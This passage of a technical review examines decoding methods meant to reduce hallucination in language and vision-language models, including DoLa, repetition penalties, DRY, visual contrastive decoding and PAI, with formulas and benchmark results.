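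Chuang and colleagues rank the methods by a combined score for truth and informativeness, which was 31.7% for the unmodified model, 36.7% for contrastive decoding and 49.1% for DoLa. The contrastive decoding score may be too high, because in all three models tested with that method, the combined score equals the product of the separate rates for truth and informativeness. The scores for DoLa and the unmodified models do not equal that product, and are probably the share of answers that were both true and informative. Comparing the separate rates is therefore safer. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) reports TruthfulQA results both with and without the rejected answers, which is another useful precaution.

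Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals come from the choice of amateur. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-33B have similar knowledge on most of these questions, but the larger model is better at following instructions, and the prompt offers "I have no comment" as an answer. The subtraction would then amplify instruction-following more than knowledge. A contrast boosts any token that the stronger prediction makes more likely, even when the difference has nothing to do with facts.

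### Tests on newer models

DoLa's gains look weaker on recent models when they write their own answers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa on three models tuned to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, FreshQA (questions about current facts) and FActScore, which splits generated biographies into single claims and checks each one. The table gives the scores with greedy decoding, then with DoLa.

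| Model | TruthfulQA, true | FreshQA, strict | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 57.2 | 30.0 → 16.8 | 47.1 → 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.3 → 65.9 | 26.3 → 26.0 | 47.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 → 58.4 | 24.3 → 21.8 | 40.7 → 28.6 |

For Llama and Qwen, informativeness on TruthfulQA also fell by five to six points, so these models were not replacing refusals with answers, as LLaMA-33B had done. One of Llama's answers with DoLa also rambles. Asked which Northern European country has scored best in the PISA school tests, Llama names Iceland (the reference answer is Estonia) and trails off with "and first, or either first, or second". A single answer is little evidence of how often this happens, and the main comparison doesn't measure repetition. Ryu and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune DoLa.

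DoLa looks better on multiple-choice tests. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report that it raised a TruthfulQA score for recognizing several true answers from 48.0% to 56.3% on an earlier version of Mistral-7B, and from 47.5% to 57.7% on Gemma-7B. They also found that DoLa's choice of layer varies less than one would expect from its design. On LLaMA-7B, it picked layer 16, the lowest available, more than 80% of the time.

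In such tests the model writes nothing, so it cannot loop, ramble or refuse. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each given answer. The scores also depend on details that matter less when a model generates text. When Chuang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised the score from 40.6% to 52.2% with the final softmax and to 63.8% without it. Leaving out the softmax, which they did only for this test, accounts for half of the reported gain.

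### How the contrast could favour a repeated word

Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa was sometimes more likely to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. They had thought it might instead produce ungrammatical text, because it plays down the early layers, which hold much of a model's knowledge of grammar, but they did not see this.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the most probable next token is a fresh word with a probability of 0.40 in the final layer and 0.20 in the early one. Another token, which would begin to repeat an earlier sentence, has 0.10 in the final layer and 0.02 in the early one. The filter removes everything below 0.04, so both tokens pass. Their scores are

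$$F(\text{fresh})=\ln\frac{0.40}{0.20}\approx 0.69\qquad F(\text{repeated})=\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02}\approx 1.61$$

Greedy decoding with DoLa picks the repeated token, although the final layer gave it only a quarter of the fresh token's probability. If no other token passed the filter, sampling would pick it 71% of the time. In general, the repeated token r beats the fresh token f if both pass the filter and

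$$\frac{q_M(r)}{q_M(f)}<\frac{q_N(r)}{q_N(f)}$$

DoLa would therefore favour repetition if the early layer gave repeated words a smaller share than the final layer does.

A model can copy an earlier sentence only through attention, and at layer 0 no attention has taken place. A prediction from layer 0 therefore depends on the current token alone, and anything the model uses from earlier text appears as a difference between that prediction and the final one. DoLa cannot distinguish a difference caused by recalling a fact from one caused by copying a sentence.

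Layer 0 is also a frequent choice. In a test on LLaMA-7B with all even-numbered layers available, it differed most from the final layer for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names. On the reasoning tasks, where the repetition appeared, Chuang and colleagues used the lower range of layers, which includes layer 0. Even layer 16, the usual choice in the upper range, comes before the prediction for "Nobel Prize" settled.

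This explanation fits the first route described earlier, in which an intervention raises the scores of words already in the text, but nobody in these studies isolated the cause. Chuang and colleagues do not report how often the text repeated with and without DoLa, or compare how the scores of used and unused words changed. The filter alone can't explain the repetition in their reasoning tests, because they used greedy decoding, which picks the top token, and the top token always passes the filter. The contrast must have changed some of the choices, perhaps by favouring used words or by changing when the EOS token is chosen.

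In the DoLa paper, GPT-4 rated the grammar and cohesion of longer answers to 80 open-ended questions, ignoring factual accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 10, DoLa raised the rating from 6.44 to 6.96 for LLaMA-7B and from 6.89 to 7.84 for LLaMA-33B, and left LLaMA-65B almost unchanged (8.04 and 8.01). This is some evidence against widespread damage to text quality. However, the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which produces fewer loops than greedy decoding, and the general set-up included the repetition penalty. Some repetition also appeared without DoLa. In one answer about Columbus, the unmodified LLaMA-33B ended two successive points with "which would have changed the course of history".

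### What the penalty does

The penalty, which Keskar and colleagues had introduced in 2019, changes the logit z of every token that has already appeared:

$$z'=\begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z>0\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

Chuang and colleagues set the repetition penalty θ at 1.2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 1.3 as the typical range. The formula needs a separate case for negative logits because dividing one by θ would raise it (−2 divided by 1.2 is −1.67) and make the repeated token more probable.

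The effect of this penalty depends on the absolute size of the logits, which is arbitrary because only the differences between them affect the tokens' relative probabilities. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 have the same relative probabilities as two with logits of 12 and 11. If the higher-scoring token in each pair has already appeared, a penalty of 1.2 lowers the 2 to 1.67, which is still above 1, but lowers the 12 to 10, which is below 11. Applied to the DoLa scores in the invented example, the same penalty would lower 1.61 to 1.34, and the repeated token would still score higher than the new one. The new token would score higher only with a θ above 2.3.

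Chuang and colleagues tried several penalty levels on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The direction was the same on both tasks:

| Method | Effect of the penalty on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified decoding | Lower |
| Contrastive decoding | Slightly higher, but still below unmodified decoding |
| DoLa | Higher |

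The penalty's opposite effects on DoLa and the unmodified model suggest that DoLa introduced repetition that interfered with the reasoning. This evidence is indirect, because accuracy does not measure repetition. The results also make it unlikely that the penalty alone produced DoLa's gains. DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's accuracy from 69.9% to 72.1% on StrategyQA and from 33.8% to 35.5% on GSM8K.

The penalty harms the unmodified model because it applies to every word that has appeared, whether or not repeating it is a mistake. A calculation has to reuse its numbers, a biography has to repeat its subject's name, and a list has to repeat its bullet symbols. As the text grows, the penalty covers more of the words that the model needs.

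*Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) describes two further effects of a penalty that is too strong. The text can drift off topic, and it can end too early because the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which has not yet appeared, keeps its logit while the logits of used words fall. In tests with the largest GPT-2, greedy decoding had a diversity score of 20.1% and an average length of 94.3 tokens. The penalty raised diversity to 99.5% but reduced the length to 86.0. Limiting the penalty to words in the last 100 tokens and adjusting the EOS score brought the length back to 94.5, with a diversity of 98.7%.

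Two simpler penalties subtract a fixed amount from the logit instead. A presence penalty subtracts it once if the token has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts it for every appearance. Neither depends on the absolute size of the logit, but both still penalize words that the text has to repeat.

### DRY penalizes only the continuation of a copy

DRY, the method in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, takes account of the order of words. At each step it looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text. If a candidate token would extend the match, DRY subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the match, n:

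$$z'=z-\lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}\qquad\text{if } n\ge L$$

The main tests used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. With these settings, a match of two tokens lowers the score of the token that would continue it by 0.8, a match of four by 2.45 and a match of six by 7.5. If the next token of a loop had a probability of 0.99, these penalties would lower it to about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.05. A word that has appeared before but does not continue a copied passage keeps its score. In the invented DoLa example, the repeated token would still have the highest score at the start of the copied sentence, but not once the match was three tokens long.

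Some text formats require exact repetition, such as the column marks of a table or the names of speakers in a dialogue. DRY therefore stops matching at certain tokens, called sequence breakers, which include line breaks, colons and quotation marks. In a test on structured text, DRY penalized a required token at 28.4% of steps without breakers and at 1.2% with the standard ones.

The main measure of loops is the share of steps at which the new token extends a copy of at least four tokens. In 16,566 texts from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced this share from 0.124 to 0.065, while an ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 0.083. Penalizing random tokens equally often gave 0.121, so nearly all of the effect came from the matching. The researchers also measured how each method affected the abilities of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using MT-Bench (conversation, rated out of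 10), MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K.

| Method | Loop measure | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.088 | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 0.065 | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 0.035 | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 0.042 | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

The ordinary penalty lowered the GSM8K score by 3.7 points, which matches what Chuang and colleagues saw in unmodified LLaMA. Banning repeated n-grams prevented the most loops but did far more damage.

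In a blind comparison of texts from Qwen2.5-7B, people preferred DRY for avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the unmodified output in 7%, with no clear difference in fluency. For formatting, they preferred DRY in 64% of cases and a repetition penalty of 1.15 in 8%. Some complained that the penalty had broken bulleted lists or produced the wrong speaker names.

The same experiments tested contrastive decoding, which produced loops at an average rate of 0.145 across three models, compared with 0.124 for unmodified text. The increase came from the smallest model, which had no smaller model to serve as the amateur and was contrasted with itself. The three-model average implies that its rate rose from 0.057 to about 0.155. The average for the other two models fell slightly, from 0.157 to 0.140. Two identical predictions contain no useful contrast, so the smallest model's increase may come from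 the plausibility constraint, which removes unlikely tokens and, with them, ways out of a loop when the model samples.

DRY catches only exact copies, so a model can still repeat a point in different words. It also roughly halved the loop measure on prompts that called for refrains and repeated labels, where some of the repetition was correct. Stopping a loop does not give the model anything true to write instead, so false items may replace repeated ones, as they did in the lists that Ivgi and colleagues studied. The researchers who tested DRY combined it with other sampling settings and a light repetition penalty, but not with DoLa, so its effect on DoLa's repetition and truthfulness is unknown.

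## Visual contrastive decoding and the audits of its gains

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares two runs of a vision-language model, one on the original image and one on a noisy copy, whereas DoLa compares two layers of one model. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* that VCD raised F1 by up to 7.4 points on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. Later studies traced most of the gains to the model answering "yes" more often and to less random sampling. They also found that VCD and related methods change the style of captions, which can itself affect hallucination.

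### A clear image minus a noisy one

VCD assumes that many hallucinated objects come from the model's prior expectations rather than from the image. Noise should strengthen the influence of these expectations because it leaves less visual information to counter them. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a black banana among other fruit. As they add noise, "black" becomes less probable and "yellow" and "green" become more probable. Noise also makes models more likely to hallucinate objects that are common in MSCOCO or that often appear with the objects in the picture.

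At each step, both runs read the same prompt and the same text so far. VCD then combines their logits for each token w:

$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w)=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{clear}}(w)-\alpha\,z_{\text{noisy}}(w)$$

The steering strength α is usually 1, which subtracts the noisy logit from twice the clear one. The noisy run's predictions still reflect grammar and common sense, so subtracting them could penalize good words. Leng and colleagues therefore added the plausibility constraint that DoLa also uses, which keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. They sampled the next token from those that remained, and compared the results with ordinary sampling without this filter.

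Related methods weaken the second run in other ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but tells the model that it is "a confused objects detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. AvisC (attentional vision calibration) keeps the image tokens that receive unusually high attention and blanks out the rest.

### When the subtraction helps

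The formula is easier to judge when rearranged. If Δ is the gap between a token's clear and noisy logits, VCD adds αΔ to the clear logit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, show what this means for a true object A that competes with a false object B. The lead of A over B changes by

$$\alpha\,(\Delta_A-\Delta_B)$$

VCD therefore helps only if the true object's gap is larger than the false one's. Suppose a picture shows a bicycle, but the model gives "bench" a logit of 2.5 and "bicycle" 2.0. If the noise lowers "bicycle" to 1.0 and "bench" to 2.2, the gaps are 1.0 and 0.3. With α at 1, the scores become 3.0 for "bicycle" and 2.8 for "bench", which puts the true object ahead. But if the noise lowers "bicycle" to 1.8 and "bench" to 1.5, the scores become 2.2 and 3.5, and the false object's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.3.

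The harmful case can arise when something in the picture misleads the model, such as a railing that looks like a bench. Noise hides the railing too, so the model gives "bench" a much lower probability when the image is noisy. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, describe a picture in which LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly counted four uncut fruits. As they added noise, the count fell to three, two and then zero, but with VCD the model still answered four. They argue that the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" with the image, and that noise does not amplify this kind of error.

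The filter also limits which answers VCD can change. *BTS* (2026), which tests a version that subtracts a prediction made without an image, points out that if no other answer is above the threshold, the answer will stay the same at any steering strength. This may be why the number of objects LLaVA-1.5-7B missed stayed at roughly 250 in each POPE split, although the study did not record the alternatives' probabilities.

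### Why POPE scores rise

Yin and colleagues first tested VCD with greedy decoding. On the random split of MSCOCO, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1% to 88.6% and its share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. On the adversarial split of GQA, another image collection, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0% while the "yes" share rose from 54.0% to 63.3%. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in both splits, so the additional "yes" answers helped on MSCOCO, where the model had been answering "yes" too rarely, and hurt on GQA, where it was already doing so too often.

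The answers shift towards "yes" because the method subtracts a prediction that leans towards "no". Given only the noisy MSCOCO images, the model answered "yes" 28.2% of the time, because it could no longer see many of the objects.

Yin and colleagues built two sham methods to show how little such a gain proves. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding.

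| Method | MSCOCO random | MSCOCO popular | MSCOCO adversarial | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| Sham prompt | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| Sham rule for close answers | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% | 76.4% |

The second sham beat VCD on every MSCOCO split and lost even more accuracy than VCD on GQA. This shows that a higher POPE accuracy is poor evidence that a model is using the image better, though it doesn't prove that VCD works in the same way as the sham inside the model. The shift also varies between models. In the *BTS* experiments, subtracting the noisy run favoured "yes" on LLaVA-1.5-7B but was nearly even between "yes" and "no" on the 13-billion-parameter version.

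Their other explanation is the filter. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a cell phone that isn't there. Ordinary sampling would answer wrongly about one time in eleven. The filter removes everything below 9.12%, so only "no" remains. Yin and colleagues tested sampling with this filter and no subtraction. Averaged over the three POPE splits, the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

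| Method | MSCOCO | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| Sampling with the filter only | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| VCD with sampling | 84.9% | 80.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | 84.8% |

The filter alone produced about three-quarters of VCD's gain on GQA and 60% on MSCOCO. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to it, which overstates its share on MSCOCO, where the extra "yes" answers probably account for much of the rest. Filtered sampling remained almost five points behind greedy decoding on GQA, though they describe the two as close. The gap remains because the filter still lets through a wrong answer that has a probability of, say, 30%. More importantly, greedy decoding was more accurate than sampled VCD on both collections and needs only one run of the model.

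VCD made false objects more common in captions. The share of captions with a false object (CHAIR-s) was 23.2% with ordinary sampling, 22.4% with the filter alone and 25.8% with VCD. Under greedy decoding, VCD raised it from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### The July 2026 reproduction

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found the same shift on 9,000 MSCOCO questions. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 41.2% to 48.2% and lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. On questions that the model had answered "yes", VCD increased the lead of the "yes" logit over the "no" logit by an average of 3.60 when the answer was correct and 3.32 when it was false. The lead grew for 96.5% of the false answers.

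They also replaced VCD's adjustment with its average, adding 1.23 to the lead of "yes" in every question. Accuracy rose to 86.5%, above both VCD and unmodified decoding. The part of the adjustment that varied with the image had therefore made the answers worse. This test is more convincing than one using a sham adjustment tuned for accuracy, because the constant came from VCD.

Their caption test covers two newer models as well as LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives CHAIR-s for 500 images.

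| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD with sampling | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID with sampling | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the filter only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The fairest comparison is between VCD and the filter alone, since both sample from tokens that pass the same filter. Adding VCD's subtraction to the filter made the result four to five points worse on every model tested. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustments on LLaVA with random numbers of the same mean and spread, CHAIR-s was 51.4%, which was also better than VCD's score.

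They conclude that none of the contrastive methods carries a useful signal about hallucination. The evidence supports this for VCD, but less clearly for SID. One of their tests counts how often a method raises the logits of hallucinated objects, but whether the model picks a real or a hallucinated object depends on the difference between their logits. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, SID changed the logits of real objects by an average of +0.505 on LLaVA and those of hallucinated objects by −0.193. SID also raised the logits of real objects relative to those of hallucinated objects on the other two models. For VCD on LLaVA, the average changes were nearly equal, at +0.061 and +0.016.

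### Testing the correction itself

The *CONCOR* experiments measure this difference directly, after checking how the filter and the "yes" shift affect the usual scores. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, turning on the filter improved the scores of VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC on both POPE and AMBER, a benchmark that includes a captioning test with 1,004 images. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) similarly reports that contrastive methods without the filter do worse than normal decoding. Comparing results with and without the filter can't show how much of the gain the filter would produce alone, because the filter may partly be repairing damage from the subtraction. The filter-only runs described above separate the two effects.

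For the "yes" shift, Chen and colleagues split the POPE results by whether the object was present.

| Method | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

VCD answered "yes" about 2.3 points more often for both present and absent objects, so its accuracy stayed the same. SID had the highest accuracy but also answered "yes" to absent objects more often than the unmodified model. AvisC improved on both present and absent objects. A uniform shift towards "yes" cannot produce that result, but less random sampling can, so the result alone does not prove that AvisC uses the image better.

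Chen and colleagues therefore designed a multiple-choice test that compares logits before any filtering. Each of its 2,000 images comes with five objects, only one of which is present. For a picture containing a backpack, the false options are a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. Some false options often appear alongside the objects in the picture, and others rarely do. The contrastive grounding margin (CGM) is the true option's gap minus the average gap of the false ones:

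$$\text{CGM}=\Delta_{\text{true}}-\overline{\Delta}_{\text{false}}$$

A positive value means that the subtraction favours the true option on average. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Method | Mean CGM | Questions with positive CGM | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
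| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD's subtraction favoured the false options more often than the true one, and tripling its strength made it worse. SID corrected the most errors but also introduced many, and its accuracy fell at the higher strength. ICD's adjustments were smaller and nearly always favoured the true option, so increasing its strength helped. These results contradict the broad claim that contrastive decoding never helps a model tell real objects from false ones.

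These results do not all carry over to other models. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD had a slightly positive mean CGM, yet accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%, so a positive mean CGM does not guarantee higher accuracy. The ranking of the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B did stay the same on two other image collections and when Chen and colleagues deleted up to a fifth of the object annotations.

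A good margin also did not predict good captions. AvisC, the best method in the multiple-choice test, hallucinated in 48.0% of its AMBER captions, compared with 46.4% for the unmodified model. SID lowered the rate to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, while VCD left it unchanged.

### How style feeds back into hallucination

One reason for the mismatch is that each word in a caption becomes context for the words after it, so a method can affect which objects are mentioned later by changing words that don't name objects. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images and counted adjectives, adverbs, numbers and spatial expressions such as "next to". VCD, ICD, SID, AvisC and a fifth contrastive method, FuzzyCD, all increased how many of these the descriptions contained per 100 words.

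They then tested whether a descriptive style could affect hallucination without any contrastive method. They chose 120 captions whose first sentence contained no false object and added one of two passages after that sentence. The neutral passage said the description continued in an ordinary manner. The other described the scene as bright, colourful and richly detailed, but named no new objects. The unmodified model continued from each passage, and the researchers cut both continuations for each image to the same length.

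| Measure | Neutral opening | Descriptive opening |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions | 135 | 195 |
| False object mentions | 32 | 47 |
| CHAIR-i | 23.70% | 24.10% |
| Continuations with a false object | 24 of 120 | 38 of 120 |
| CHAIR-s | 20.00% | 31.67% |

The descriptive opening made the model name 44% more objects in the same amount of text, so more continuations contained at least one error, even though the chance that any one mention was false hardly changed. If every mention had a 24% chance of being false, independently of the others, the increase from 1.1 to 1.6 mentions per continuation would raise CHAIR-s by about nine points, which is most of the observed rise of almost twelve points.

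The experiment probably overstates the effect of adjectives. The neutral passage also contains a promise of no "specific details, or new visual information", which may have discouraged the model from naming further objects. The descriptive passage mentions red, blue, green and yellow tones whether or not the picture contains them. The difference in CHAIR-s is only about twice its standard error with 120 images, if the two sets of continuations are treated as independent.

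A second experiment used openings written with the contrastive methods. When the unmodified model wrote the continuation, the hallucination rate in the continuation was 21.26% after its own openings, about 22.5% after those written with VCD, ICD or SID, and 23.28% after those written with AvisC. The openings had a similar but smaller effect when each method also wrote the continuation, adding between 0.19 percentage points for SID and 1.44 for AvisC.

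A method can therefore correct an object at one step but make later errors more likely through the style it introduces. These openings had a much smaller effect than the artificial passages did, and the effect may come from something other than descriptive words. It also seems too small to explain by itself why AvisC did so well on multiple-choice questions and so poorly in captions.

### Starting more sentences with "The"

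A change of style can also reduce hallucination. Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, started from the observation that a model's predictions depend less on the image as the text grows longer. The first prediction comes directly after the image and the prompt, so they save its logits and add a share of them at every later step t:

$$z'_t(w)=z_t(w)+\gamma\,(1-e^{-\lambda t})\,z_0(w)$$

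With their settings of γ = 0.3 and λ = 0.05, the share is zero for the first token, 0.19 after 20 tokens and nearly 0.3 after 100. The method runs the model only once, so it takes about as long as normal decoding, while VCD takes about twice as long.

The saved logits favour objects visible in the image, but also words that begin a caption, especially "The". On AMBER, the share of sentences beginning with "The" rose from 67.4% to 89.4%. Ha and colleagues tested the two influences separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B by keeping only part of the saved logits. "Cover" is AMBER's counterpart to object recall.

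| Saved logits used | Hallucinated mentions | Captions with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 11.9% | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| Nouns only | 9.2% | 41.1% | 50.3% |
| "The" only | 6.5% | 29.9% | 50.6% |
| All | 5.7% | 30.7% | 50.3% |

Boosting the word "The" thus did nearly as much as the whole method, probably because "the" tends to refer to something the text has already named, while "a" tends to introduce something new. In captions from LLaVA-1.5, 2.0% of the words after "the" were hallucinated objects, compared with 10.5% after "a". Boosting "The" steers the model back to objects it has already described, and the objects it names earliest are usually the least likely to be hallucinated.

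Part of the gain again comes from the plausibility filter and the choice of baseline. Removing the filter from the full method raised the share of captions with a hallucination from about 31% to 39.7%. Greedy decoding alone had a rate of 32.4%. Adding the method lowered this to 25.2%, so some benefit remained, but Cover fell from 50.5% to 48.8%. On POPE, the method scored exactly the same as the filter alone, as expected when the answer is a single word and the added share starts at zero.

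Ha and colleagues recognized that starting so many sentences the same way could make the text monotonous, and they checked its quality in several ways. Average length hardly changed, from 79.6 to 78.6 words. They found no unexpected capitalized words mid-sentence in the AMBER captions, although a stray "The" appeared mid-sentence when they switched the filter off. GPT-4V rated the modified captions higher for accuracy, detail and diversity of expression, with the diversity score rising from 5.36 to 6.34 out of 10.

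The diversity score is weak evidence. GPT-4V was prompted to pay special attention to hallucination, and in a published example it marked down the unmodified caption's expression partly because that caption "hallucinates too much". In the same example, a caption made with γ at 0.7 received a higher diversity score even though all four of its sentences began with "The", two of them with "The bench". The unmodified caption also always came first in the prompt, which may have affected the ratings. Counting repeated sentence openings and n-grams would have tested for repetition more directly.

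### Text quality and repetition

VCD itself may damage the text in ways that object counts don't measure. In *Beyond Logits*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that LLaVA-1.5-7B captions made with VCD scored below those from ordinary decoding on CIDEr, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BLEU, which measure overlap with captions written by people. GPT-5 also rated the VCD captions lower. They suggest that because both runs give high scores to words such as "the" and "of", the subtraction lowers the scores of these words relative to words that depend on the image. These results support the claim that VCD lowers quality, but they come from researchers proposing a rival method, and overlap also falls when a fluent caption uses different words or includes more detail.

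None of these studies reports a measure of repetition. Yin and colleagues report accuracy, object errors and general benchmark scores. Bendre and colleagues compare the sets of distinct words and word pairs in two texts, so a caption that repeated one sentence ten times would count the same as one that used it once. The *CONCOR* experiments used no repetition penalty, so loops could have appeared, but Chen and colleagues did not count them.

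Judging by its formula, VCD may be less prone than DoLa to copying earlier sentences. DoLa's early layer may not have used the earlier text yet, whereas both of VCD's runs process it in full. A word that is probable only because it continues a copied phrase should therefore have a small gap between the two runs and gain little. A visible object that the caption has already named could still have a large gap, so VCD might mention it again in new sentences.

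The filter can also remove the tokens that would break a loop. Greedy decoding gave the lowest CHAIR-s in the tests by Bendre and colleagues, but it is prone to loops. A study that recommends greedy decoding for its lower hallucination rate should therefore report how often the captions repeat themselves or reach the length limit.

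## PAI and other methods that amplify attention to the image

PAI (Pay Attention to Image) changes a model's attention weights so that each new word depends more on the picture and less on the words before it. It acts earlier than VCD, which changes the model's final scores. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) reported in *Paying More Attention to Image* that PAI cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a false object from 46.6% to 24.8%. Later studies found that PAI also makes captions repeat themselves, and that raising attention to the caption's own text can reduce hallucination about as much without causing this repetition.

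### Why attention to the image fades

LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, and this number stays fixed as the caption grows. The attention weights always add up to 1, so attention to each new token leaves less for the image. If every written token received seven times the weight of an image token, then, ignoring the prompt, the image would get 89% of the attention after ten written tokens and 45% after a hundred.

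Competition can't fully explain the fading, because it differs between layers. Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention to the image falls quickly in the first ten layers but stays fairly stable in the last ten. They also found that a model attends to the image less when it mentions an object again than when it first names it, and long captions contain more of these later mentions.

As a deeper cause, Liu and colleagues suggest that training converts the image into a form the language model can process like text, and that the language model then dominates. They did not test this directly, but they showed that the text alone can produce a false object. They took captions up to the point where a hallucinated object appeared, removed the image, and let three models continue. In a substantial share of cases, the same object appeared within the next ten tokens.

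It is less clear whether low attention to the image causes hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) sorted about 3,000 object mentions into nine groups by how strongly LLaVA was attending to the image. About 28% of the objects in the group with the least attention were hallucinated, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention. But hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, when attention to the image has dropped. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared objects at the same position, the hallucinated ones usually received as much attention as the real ones, or more.

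Running out of clear things to describe may contribute to hallucination as much as fading attention to the image does. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) made hallucinations appear earlier by cropping the image to about a third of its area, or by putting two sentences of description in the prompt. They argue that a model avoids repeating what the context already contains, and so mentions uncertain objects sooner. If so, a method that discourages the model from mentioning uncertain objects could leave it with little to write except repeats.

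### How PAI changes the attention

PAI raises the raw attention score a of every image token j (the match between its key and the current query) before softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a'_j=a_j+\alpha\,|a_j|$$

Liu and colleagues set the steering strength α to 0.5 for LLaVA and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens. PAI amplifies attention to the image at every step and in every attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) outside the early layers. Because the attention weights still add up to 1, the text receives less attention whenever the image receives more.

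The formula is meant to strengthen the model's existing focus within the image, but it does so only when scores are positive. With α at 0.5, scores of 1 and 2 become 1.5 and 3, which widens the gap. Scores of −6 and −2 become −3 and −1, so the less relevant patch gains more and the model's focus weakens. Negative scores seem to be common, because BRACS, the method that Jana and colleagues propose, treats an average raw score of −5 as sufficient attention to the image in LLaVA. PAI may therefore spread attention over parts of the image that the model had been right to ignore, though none of these studies measured this.

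Like VCD, PAI also contrasts the model's prediction with a weaker one, in this case made without the image:

$$p'=\gamma\,p(\text{with image})-(\gamma-1)\,p(\text{without image})$$

Liu and colleagues describe the operation as a subtraction of logits, but their formula contains probabilities. They set γ at 1.1, which makes the contrast a tenth as strong as it is at VCD's usual setting.

On LLaVA, the attention change produces nearly all of the effect. With α at 0.5, raising γ from 1.1 to 2.0 only changed CHAIR-s from 24.6% to 24.2%. The results depend far more on α:

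| α, with γ = 1.1 | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.2% | 13.8% | 75.9% |
| 0.2 | 47.4% | 13.6% | 76.9% |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 12.4% | 76.9% |
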